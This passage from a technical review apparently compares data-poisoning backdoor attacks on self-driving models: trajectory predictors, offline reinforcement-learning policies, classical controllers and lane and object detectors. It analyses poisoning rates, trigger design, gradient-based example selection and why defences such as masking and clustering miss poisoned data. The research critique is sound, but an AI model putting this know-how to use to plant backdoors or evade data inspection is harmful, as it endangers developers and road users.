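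| What training hides | Unpoisoned model, ordinary inputs | 10% poisoned, triggered inputs | 30% poisoned, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past positions except the latest | +0.02 | +2 | +0.3 |
| Half of the past positions | +0.5 | +0.5 | within 0.1 |
| Each vehicle except the target, with 75% probability | +0.1 | rises to 7.5 in total | +0.8 |

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, hiding whole vehicles came close to removing the backdoor. The forecasts were 7.5 metres from the attacker's path, only about a metre closer than those of a model that had never seen the trigger. At 30 percent, the same defence moved the forecasts less than a metre further from the attacker's path. Testing the defence at only one of these rates would have been misleading.

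The difference makes sense if hiding vehicles lowers the effective poisoning rate. The trigger car remains visible in about a quarter of the poisoned examples in any pass through the data. At a nominal rate of 10 percent, about 2.5 percent of all examples then link the trigger to the response, compared with about 7.5 percent at a nominal rate of 30 percent. Only the second figure exceeds the 5 percent that was enough without a defence. In the remaining poisoned examples, which make up about 7.5 or 22.5 percent of the data, the target brakes with no trigger in view, which further weakens the link.

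The third defence helps a person search for poisoned examples. It groups the future paths into clusters, and the inspector looks at enough examples from each cluster to have a 99 percent chance of seeing the attacker's response. If half of a cluster is poisoned, seven examples are enough, because 0.5⁷ is less than 0.01. The inspector had to look at fewer than 200 of the 9,041 examples, even at a poisoning rate of 5 percent.

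Finding a poisoned example by random inspection takes less work than that limit suggests. If *p* is the poisoning rate, the chance of missing every poisoned example in *n* random picks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 99 percent chance of finding at least one requires 90 picks at a rate of 5 percent, 44 at 10 percent and 13 at 30 percent. Messaoud and colleagues changed their verdict in the abstract of the 2024 version, where they report that off-road checks, masking and clustering do no better than manual inspection of random examples. They still recommend off-road checks and clustering in the conclusion, apparently because that text was left over from the earlier version.

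All of this assumes that an inspector recognises an odd manoeuvre on sight. If so, the inspector could expose the attack in an afternoon at the poisoning rates in the study. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 32 examples in this dataset, the inspector would need about 4,600 picks, but neither group tested whether so few poisoned examples could plant a backdoor.

### A second attack, with a one-metre threshold

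Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, calculate the trigger instead of choosing a manoeuvre by hand. Their attacker has the training data but not the victim's model, so the attacker uses a different model as a stand-in. The attacker uses it to adjust the past path of the car closest to the self-driving car and give that car a harmful future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. The attacker then bends the lanes on the map until the harmful path looks like normal driving. This is the driving equivalent of clean-label poisoning, because anyone inspecting the data sees a car following its lane.

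The researchers adapted the two usual measurements from classification. An attack on a triggered input succeeds if the poisoned model's error is more than 1 metre higher than a clean model's. A forecast for an ordinary input counts as correct if poisoning raised its error by less than 0.5 metres. The 1-metre limit is the space on each side of a car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane.

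The table gives their results at a 5 percent poisoning rate, with errors as ADE in metres. They tested some victims with several stand-in models, and for these the table shows the stand-in with the highest success. The first two models were trained on nuScenes and the others on Argoverse, a larger dataset whose forecasts cover three seconds.

| Victim model | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Poisoned model, ordinary inputs | Poisoned model, triggered inputs | Ordinary forecasts still correct | Attack success |
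|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91% | 74% |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89% | 77% |
| HiVT | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95% | 91% |
| TNT | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92% | 91% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86% | 89% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82% | 80% |

The attack could plausibly go unnoticed in HiVT, whose ordinary error rose by 9 centimetres, but not in MMTransformer, whose ordinary error more than doubled, although Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable. The share of correct forecasts does not show how much the error rose, because a forecast that got worse by 0.6 metres counts the same as one that got worse by 6. The rise in ordinary error also depended on the stand-in model. With HiVT as the stand-in, TNT's ordinary error rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, and only 73 percent of its ordinary forecasts stayed within the limit.

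The success rate also depends on whether the threshold applies to the average error (ADE) or to the error at the last point (FDE). With the same 1-metre threshold, LaPred's rate is 77 percent by ADE and 93 percent by FDE. Forecasts tend to drift further from the reference over time, so the error is more likely to exceed a fixed threshold at the end of six seconds than on average.

Raising the rate further, to 10, 20 and 50 percent, increased attack success but made ordinary forecasts much worse. At 50 percent poisoning, 71 percent of TNT's ordinary forecasts still counted as correct, 21 points fewer than at 5 percent. For LaneGCN, the share was 42.1 percent, a fall of up to 46 points, so more than half of its ordinary forecasts were at least half a metre worse than before. A developer with a clean model for comparison would notice this, so results at that rate are weak evidence about a realistic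 attack.

### Which examples the attacker poisons

Wu, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* that the usual random selection ignores that some examples contribute more to a backdoor than others. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues instead pick the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the model's weights most. The table compares this with random selection at a 5 percent poisoning rate.

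| Victim model | Random examples | Examples with large gradients |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 86% | 91% |
| TNT | 84% | 91% |
| MMTransformer | 70% | 80% |
| LaneGCN | 71% | 89% |

With random selection, the attack on HiVT had a 90 percent success rate when 10 percent of the examples were poisoned and 93 percent when 20 percent were. Selecting 5 percent of the examples by gradient worked better than selecting 10 percent at random. For TNT, too, the gradient result at 5 percent fell between the random results at 10 and 20 percent. A poisoning rate from this study therefore indicates little about the strength of the attack unless the selection method is also given.

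The attacker's knowledge of the model made a difference of similar size. In a test in the supplement to the conference version of *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, giving the stand-in the same design as the victim raised success from 91 to 96 percent for HiVT and from 79 to 86 percent for MMTransformer. In the preprint, an attacker who could see only half of the training data still had 86 percent success against HiVT, although the share of ordinary forecasts that stayed correct fell from 95 to 83 percent.

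### Identical results from two experiments

The preprint has a problem that affects its evidence on higher rates. One experiment increased the number of attacking cars from one to four. Another increased the poisoning rate from 5 to 50 percent, with examples chosen by gradient. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report the same 16 success rates for both:

| Attacking cars in one experiment | Poisoning rate in the other | HiVT | TNT | MMTransformer | LaneGCN |
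|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91.11 | 90.74 | 79.99 | 89.24 |
| 2 | 10% | 94.29 | 92.65 | 80.07 | 90.37 |
| 3 | 20% | 95.47 | 95.78 | 84.63 | 91.58 |
| 4 | 50% | 98.02 | 96.22 | 87.27 | 93.23 |

The first row should match, because both experiments use one car at a 5 percent rate as their basic set-up. The other 12 results come from different conditions and would not agree to two decimal places by chance, so at least one set must be wrong.

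Two details suggest that the error is in the results for the poisoning rate. The preprint also charts success against poisoning rate, and the chart's labels for HiVT appear to be 91.1, 94.5, 95.9 and 99.9 percent, but the last three figures in the table are lower. The text on the number of cars describes a gain of about 7 points for HiVT and MMTransformer, which matches the results listed for one to four cars.

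The third detail is another repeated number, 83.66 percent. It appears both as LaneGCN's success with random selection at a 10 percent poisoning rate and as the share of its ordinary forecasts that stayed correct with two attacking cars. It fits well among the ordinary forecast results, where the neighbouring values are 86.46 and 75.47. Among the poisoning rate results, it makes success jump by 13 points between rates of 5 and 10 percent and then by only 3 points between 10 and 20 percent. Someone may have started the poisoning rate table from a copy of the other one and not replaced every figure, but that is only a guess, and a correction from the researchers would be better evidence.

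The supplement is also inconsistent. The main results give HiVT a success rate of 91.11 percent and a clean score of 95.30 percent. Two of the supplement's tables match these figures, but two others swap them. One of the swapped tables lists a success rate that falls from 95.30 percent at a threshold of 1 metre to 89.18 percent at 2 metres. Correcting the column labels would not fix this table, because a clean score should rise as the permitted error grows. The attack probably still works at a stricter threshold, but the exact figures are unreliable.

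The repeated rows do not affect the results at 5 percent or the clean scores at 50 percent, which the text gives separately. They cast doubt on how quickly success rises as the poisoning rate increases beyond 5 percent when the attacker chooses examples by gradient. Success also rises with random selection, from 86 to 96 percent against HiVT as the poisoning rate increases tenfold. Both sets of figures support the modest conclusion in the abstract of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' 2024 conference version that the attack works under constrained conditions.

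### Why the two 5 percent results are not comparable

| | Messaoud and colleagues | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of success | Forecast close to the attacker's path | Error more than 1 metre above a clean model's |
| Trigger | A manoeuvre defined by hand | A path calculated with a stand-in model |
| Labels | Changed | Changed, with the map altered to match |
| Choice of examples | No selection rule given | Largest gradients |
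| Poisoned examples at 5% | 1,609 | About 1,600 on nuScenes, 10,300 on Argoverse |

The difference in the first row matters most. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues count a higher error as success, so a forecast can be wrong in any direction and still count. If the attacker wanted the model to predict a left turn and it predicted a sudden stop, the attack would still succeed. Messaoud and colleagues would treat the same forecast as a failure to learn the backdoor. They also check forecasts against the real path, which is the closest thing to a shared measure. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the average error rose by 3.2 metres for braking and 1.1 metres for turning. Both are above the 1-metre limit, but the averages don't show what share of forecasts exceeded it.

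The error sizes are not comparable either. Autobot's ordinary ADE of 3.5 metres is for a single forecast over six seconds, while the models on Argoverse forecast only three seconds. A 1-metre rise is about one and a half times HiVT's ordinary error of 0.66 metres, but less than a third of Autobot's.

The number of poisoned examples also differs. Argoverse has about 206,000 training sequences, so poisoning 5 percent of it takes more than six times as many examples as poisoning 5 percent of nuScenes. Attack success was higher on Argoverse, at 80 to 91 percent compared with 74 to 77 percent on nuScenes. The extra examples could be the reason, but the experiments also used different victim models and forecast lengths. If driving backdoors need a fixed number of examples, as the language-model backdoors mostly did, the rate required on Argoverse would be well below 5 percent. Neither group tested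 this by varying the size of the dataset.

### Instances and scenes

Both groups count prediction instances, and on nuScenes these are far from independent. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. The training, validation and test sets together contain 49,787 instances, about 50 per scene. Each instance covers eight seconds of one vehicle's movement, two in the past and six in the future. A vehicle that stays in view for a whole scene can provide up to 25 instances if a new one starts every half second, and each shares seven and a half of its eight seconds with the next.

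The same 5 percent rate can therefore affect very different numbers of scenes. If the attacker poisons every instance in a scene before moving on to the next, the 1,609 poisoned instances come from about 32 scenes. If the attacker picks instances at random, the chance that a scene with 50 instances contains no poisoned ones is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so about 92 percent of the scenes contain at least one. At a rate of 10 percent, almost all scenes do.

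These cases correspond to different attackers. Someone who contributes recordings from a few cars might control every instance in 32 scenes but none in the others. Altering 5 percent of instances at random requires access to nearly the whole collection after the cars have recorded it. Messaoud and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of training scenarios altered, which does not distinguish between these cases.

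Random selection also creates inconsistencies that a developer could look for automatically. If the attacker inserts a braking car into one instance but not its neighbours, the car is missing from instances that cover almost the same seconds. The unmodified neighbours might also help the model learn to respond to the inserted car, because they show the target vehicle's real future in nearly the same situation without it.

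An attacker who alters the recording itself avoids the contradictions, but one alteration can then count as several altered instances because the instances overlap, as the windows of a traffic record do. One altered passage in the middle of a scene can affect all 25 of a vehicle's instances, so 1,609 altered instances could come from as few as 65 passages. Only some of those instances would have the whole trigger in the past two seconds and the whole response in the next six. A study that reported scenes, altered passages and complete trigger–response pairs separately would show how much of the recorded driving an attacker has to control.

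## Driving policies and road perception: how rates differ between tasks

Unlike a trajectory prediction model, a driving policy controls the car's steering, acceleration and braking. Two studies planted backdoors in driving policies at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, but one apparently counted whole drives and the other counted single time steps. The same poisoned data can give very different rates under the two definitions. In studies of lane and object detection, the rate is the share of images that are poisoned, and attacks worked at rates of 1 to 3 percent.

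### Ten percent of the drives

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on a fixed log of earlier drives instead of on new driving. For each time step, the log contains the state (what the car sensed), the action (steering and throttle) and the reward.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, poisoned logs from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Their attacker can change the data, perhaps as a hired annotator, but does not control training. The trigger is a manoeuvre by other cars. The attacker adds drives containing it, replaces the policy's action with a harmful one, such as a sudden left turn, and gives that action a favourable reward.

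The team used a 10 percent poisoning rate for every trigger to be consistent with earlier work, apparently *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning. The rate seems to be a share of drives, because the team added whole drives to the log.

A drive is a long sequence of actions, so there is no single output to compare with the attacker's choice. Chen and colleagues used three measures, each averaged over 100 test drives: the total reward, the mission violation rate (the share of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination), and the ADE between the car's path and a clean policy's. The table shows the mission violation rate for poisoned policies without and with the trigger, in that order.

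| Trigger | Easy route | Medium route | Hard route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at the same time | 0 → 100% | 15 → 100% | 33 → 100% |
| One car passes, another overtakes | 0 → 100% | 21 → 89% | 29 → 100% |
| One car brakes, another overtakes | 0 → 90% | 34 → 73% | 21 → 56% |

A clean policy failed 0, 23 and 18 percent of the time on the three routes, so the backdoor does not cause all of the failures. At the same poisoning rate, the third trigger was much less effective than the first on the hard route, probably because it requires more complicated coordination between the two cars.

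None of the three measures directly checks whether the car performed the attacker's manoeuvre; a car that stopped instead of turning left would also fail its mission. The ADE was between 43 and 107 with the trigger and less than 2 without it. The distances are probably this large because the clean policy keeps driving after the poisoned one has crashed. As in the study by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, a higher error counts as success.

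The team trained two kinds of policy on the hard route with 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data poisoned. As the rate rose, the trigger, two cars passing at the same time, caused more mission failures, and the reward on ordinary drives fell. Policies trained with Coptidice, the algorithm used for the table, already failed on every drive with the trigger at 10 percent, so a higher rate could increase failures only for other algorithms. The experiment doesn't show how little poisoning would have been enough, because 10 percent was the lowest rate tested.

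### The same poisoned drives under different algorithms

The trigger's effect depended heavily on the training algorithm. On the hard route, it raised the failure rate from 33 to 100 percent with Coptidice and from 37 to 78 percent with BCQ. With behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions, the failure rate was 35 percent without the trigger and 31 percent with it, although Chen and colleagues describe the attack as successful on all three algorithms. On the easy route, the trigger did raise behavioural cloning's failure rate, from 33 to 90 percent.

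A safety filter can raise the effective poisoning rate. One version of behavioural cloning learns only from drives with a low safety cost. Poisoned drives have low costs and pass the filter, but some clean drives are removed, so the poisoned share of the remaining data grows. On hard routes, the trigger caused failures on 31 percent of drives without the filter and 71 percent with it. The filter may explain this increase, but that is uncertain because the difference was only 2 percentage points on each of the other routes.

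The attacker also supplies more data than the nominal rate counts. For every poisoned drive, the team added a "patch" drive with a similar manoeuvre and the correct action, like the negative examples in the composite attack on language models. If 10 percent of the finished dataset is poisoned, another 10 percent is patch drives, so the attacker has supplied a fifth of the data. Adding the patch drives reduced failures caused by manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger from 78–100 percent to 9–13 percent of medium and hard drives, and the real trigger worked as well as before.

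Chen and colleagues also found that attacks with more cars caused fewer failures at a fixed rate, and concluded that complex triggers need more poisoning. But the results for a single passing car are doubtful. On the medium and hard routes, all six figures for the poisoned policy are identical to those for two cars passing together, even though the attacker wanted the car to brake in one experiment and turn left in the other. At least one set is probably a copying error. The weaker results for the braking-and-overtaking trigger still support their conclusion.

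These policies are "end-to-end" in that one model chooses the steering and throttle. Their input is a list of 259 numbers from the simulator, including distances to nearby objects, rather than camera images. The team left systems with separate perception and planning modules for future work, so the 10 percent result may not carry over to them or to driving models that process images and language.

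### Ten percent of the time steps

*BAFFLE* defines the poisoning rate as the share of experiences in the log that are poisoned, where an experience is the state, action and reward at one time step. The attacker picks experiences at random and replaces them with ones in which a bad action follows the trigger and earns a high reward. The experiments cover three robot-control tasks and one driving task, Carla-Lane, in which the car has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles. The driving log has 100,000 experiences, so a 10 percent rate means 10,000 poisoned ones, compared with 100,000 or 200,000 in the robot tasks.

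The researchers chose a 10 percent poisoning rate for their main experiments with the trigger based on its effect on ordinary performance. They trained nine algorithms on logs with 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the experiences poisoned and measured the return (total reward) without the trigger. The return tended to fall as the rate rose. At 10 percent it fell by 0.7 percent on the driving task and by 3.4 percent on average over all four tasks, which the researchers considered acceptable. The choice therefore reflects how much poisoning the policy could tolerate rather than how much the backdoor needed, and 10 percent was again the lowest nonzero rate tested.

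Adding poisoned experiences instead of replacing clean ones made little difference, only 0.9 percent on average over the tasks and rates.

The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by placing each return on a scale from the worst policy they could train (−143 on the driving task) to the best clean one (440). The backdoor's success is the percentage by which a policy's score on this scale falls when the trigger appears. For example, behavioural cloning had a return of 400 without the trigger and 207 with it. These are 543 and 350 points above the worst policy, so the fall is 193/543, or 35.5 percent.

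The measured success also depends on how the trigger appears during the test. An average test drive with a clean policy lasted about 200 time steps. With the same policies and poisoning rate, the return on the driving task fell by 20 percent on average when the trigger appeared in every tenth step, or about 20 times, and by 47 percent when it appeared for 20 steps in a row.

The 47 percent average includes several policies that could hardly drive. The table lists all nine, with results for a trigger lasting 20 steps. The last column shows how many poisoned observations the researchers found with activation clustering, a defence that looks for separate groups in a network's internal activity.

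| Algorithm | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Fall | Poisoned observations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 379 | 9% | 100% |
| CQL | 419 | 216 | 36% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 400 | 207 | 36% | 100% |
| BCQ | 221 | 23 | 54% | 0% |
| TD3+BC | 49 | −18 | 32% | 91% |
| AWAC | 31 | −54 | 49% | 0% |
| BEAR | 22 | −65 | 53% | 0% |
| SAC-off | −16 | −135 | 94% | 9% |
| PLAS-P | −34 | −104 | 64% | 34% |

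The three policies that drove well lost 27 percent on average. The largest loss, 94 percent, was for a policy that already scored near the bottom of the scale. Clustering also found every poisoned observation for the three policies that drove well, although for behavioural cloning about half of the observations it flagged were clean. On the driving task, *BAFFLE*'s conclusion that the attack is hard to detect depends mainly on policies a developer would be unlikely to use.

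Both defences that search the data depend on the poisoning rate. The researchers treated a cluster as poisoned only if it held less than 35 percent of the observations. At a 40 percent poisoning rate, this rule would miss the poisoned observations even if they formed a perfectly separate cluster. For the other defence, spectral signatures, the researchers capped removals at 1.2 times the number of poisoned observations, a number that a real defender would not know.

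### Converting drives into time steps

If Chen and colleagues took their 10 percent from *BAFFLE*, they applied it to a different unit. A drive of 200 time steps contains 200 decisions, and offline algorithms usually learn from individual steps sampled from the whole log. The share of poisoned steps therefore often describes the policy's training data better than the share of poisoned drives.

The share of drives that are poisoned equals the share of steps that are poisoned only if poisoned and clean drives have the same average length and every step of a poisoned drive counts as poisoned. In the MetaDrive logs, poisoned drives were typically much shorter than clean ones. Suppose a log has 900 clean drives of 200 steps each, and the attacker adds 100 drives of 50 steps each. In each added drive, the other cars take 30 steps to complete the trigger manoeuvre, and the attacker's action fills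 the remaining 20.

| What counts as poisoned | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All time steps in those drives | 5,000 | 185,000 | 2.7% |
| Time steps with the attacker's action | 2,000 | 185,000 | 1.1% |

The attacker would have to add 400 of these short drives to reach 10 percent of all time steps, and they would then make up 31 percent of the drives in the log.

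Selecting time steps at random reverses the difference. If an attacker alters 10 percent of the steps at random, the chance that a 200-step drive contains no altered step is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The poisoning rate is then 10 percent by time step and practically 100 percent by drive. As with the nuScenes instances, the attacker needs access to the whole log.

### Ten percent of the logged numbers

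*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study of the controllers that carry out a driving plan, uses an even smaller unit. It attacked adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems that used classical controllers rather than neural networks. Engineers use logged data to tune the few settings that determine how these controllers behave, and the poisoning rate is the share of individual numbers in the log that the attacker alters.

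One of the lane-keeping controllers uses three numbers per time step: the car's position in the lane, its angle and the steering command. Altering 10 percent of the numbers could therefore affect from 10 to 30 percent of the time steps, depending on whether the altered numbers share time steps.

The backdoor makes the controller overreact to a disturbance that repeats at a particular frequency, such as a car ahead that keeps speeding up and slowing down. Burbano and colleagues measured the backdoor's strength by the largest amplification at any frequency. The table gives their lane-keeping results as multiples, converted from decibels.

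| Largest change to any number | 0% altered | 10% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% of the largest value in the log | 1.0× | 1.1× | 3.0× | 3.5× |
| 0.1% of the largest value in the log | 1.0× | 2.5× | 3.9× | 5.0× |

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, the smaller changes had almost no effect, while the larger ones more than doubled the controller's response. An attacker can therefore make up for a low rate by changing each number more.

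Amplification is not an attack success rate, and these rates are hard to link to the driving tests. In those tests, cars with a backdoored controller moved 43 or 62 percent of their width into the next lane, depending on the controller type. Burbano and colleagues say that altering 10 percent of the numbers by the larger amount produced the same amplification as in the driving tests, but elsewhere in the paper they list that amplification for the other type of lane-keeping controller.

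### Lane detection per image

Models for road perception take images as input, so the poisoning rate is easier to define. *BadNets* gave no rate for its traffic-sign detectors, but *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2026) tests five rates for an attack that shifts the position of detected lanes. It uses CULane, a road-image dataset, and the rate is the share of training images poisoned. One percent is 177 images, so the training set had about 17,700. CULane's standard training set has 88,880, which suggests that the researchers used about a fifth of it.

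| Poisoning rate | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, attack success | 64.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| LaneATT, clean accuracy | 75.3% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| RESA, attack success | 68.2% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| RESA, clean accuracy | 80.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 77.2% |

An attacker would gain little by poisoning more than 3 percent of the images. Raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent increased attack success by 8 points for LaneATT and 7 for RESA. Going from 3 to 10 percent added only 2 points for each model and lowered clean accuracy by 1 or 2. At 15 percent, attack success and clean accuracy were both slightly worse than at 10.

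The maximum success rate is well below the 99 percent or more that simple image backdoors often reach. It is close to the models' clean accuracy, perhaps because a detector that misplaces some lanes in ordinary images will also fail to put some lanes where the attacker wants them. More poisoning would not fix those errors. Trigger size affected success more than the poisoning rate did over the range tested. With LaneATT, success rose from 32 percent with a trigger 10 pixels wide to 74 percent with one 40 pixels wide.

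The trigger in this test was a patch of mud, which the researchers did not find in the clean images. Their other trigger, a traffic cone, resembles shapes in 129 clean images. If all of those are in the training set alongside the 177 poisoned images at a 1 percent rate, only 58 percent of the images with a cone-like shape would train the model to give the attacker's response. At a 10 percent rate, the share would be 93 percent. The minimum rate could therefore be higher for the cone, as it was for the common manoeuvres in trajectory prediction.

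### Object detection per image and per object

*CIS-BA*, the object-detection study in which attack success levelled off above a rate of 0.9 percent, also calculates the rate as a share of images. Its trigger is an arrangement of two objects, such as a person under an umbrella. The attacker changes only the labels of images that already contain this arrangement. In MS-COCO, a general collection of photographs, 1,779 of the 118,287 training images qualified, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent.

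Those images contain 3,645 suitable pairs of objects, about two per image. The training set has about 860,000 labelled objects, so changing one label in each pair alters at most 0.4 percent of the labels. Some versions of the attack change the labels of both objects, which raises the share to about 0.8 percent. The rate per image is 1.5 percent in both cases.

Only 1.5 percent of the images contain this trigger, so the attacker cannot exceed that rate. The 0.9 percent threshold, about 1,065 images, is therefore 60 percent of the highest possible rate. A rate of 10 percent would require a much more common arrangement, which would also set off the backdoor by accident more often.

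This suggests another explanation for the threshold. If the researchers lowered the rate by leaving some of the 1,779 images with their correct labels, the detector would learn from those images to ignore the trigger. At a rate of 0.9 percent, 60 percent of the images with the trigger would have the attacker's labels, and at 0.75 percent, half would. The attack may therefore need the attacker's labels on a majority of the images that contain the trigger, rather than on 0.9 percent of the whole dataset.
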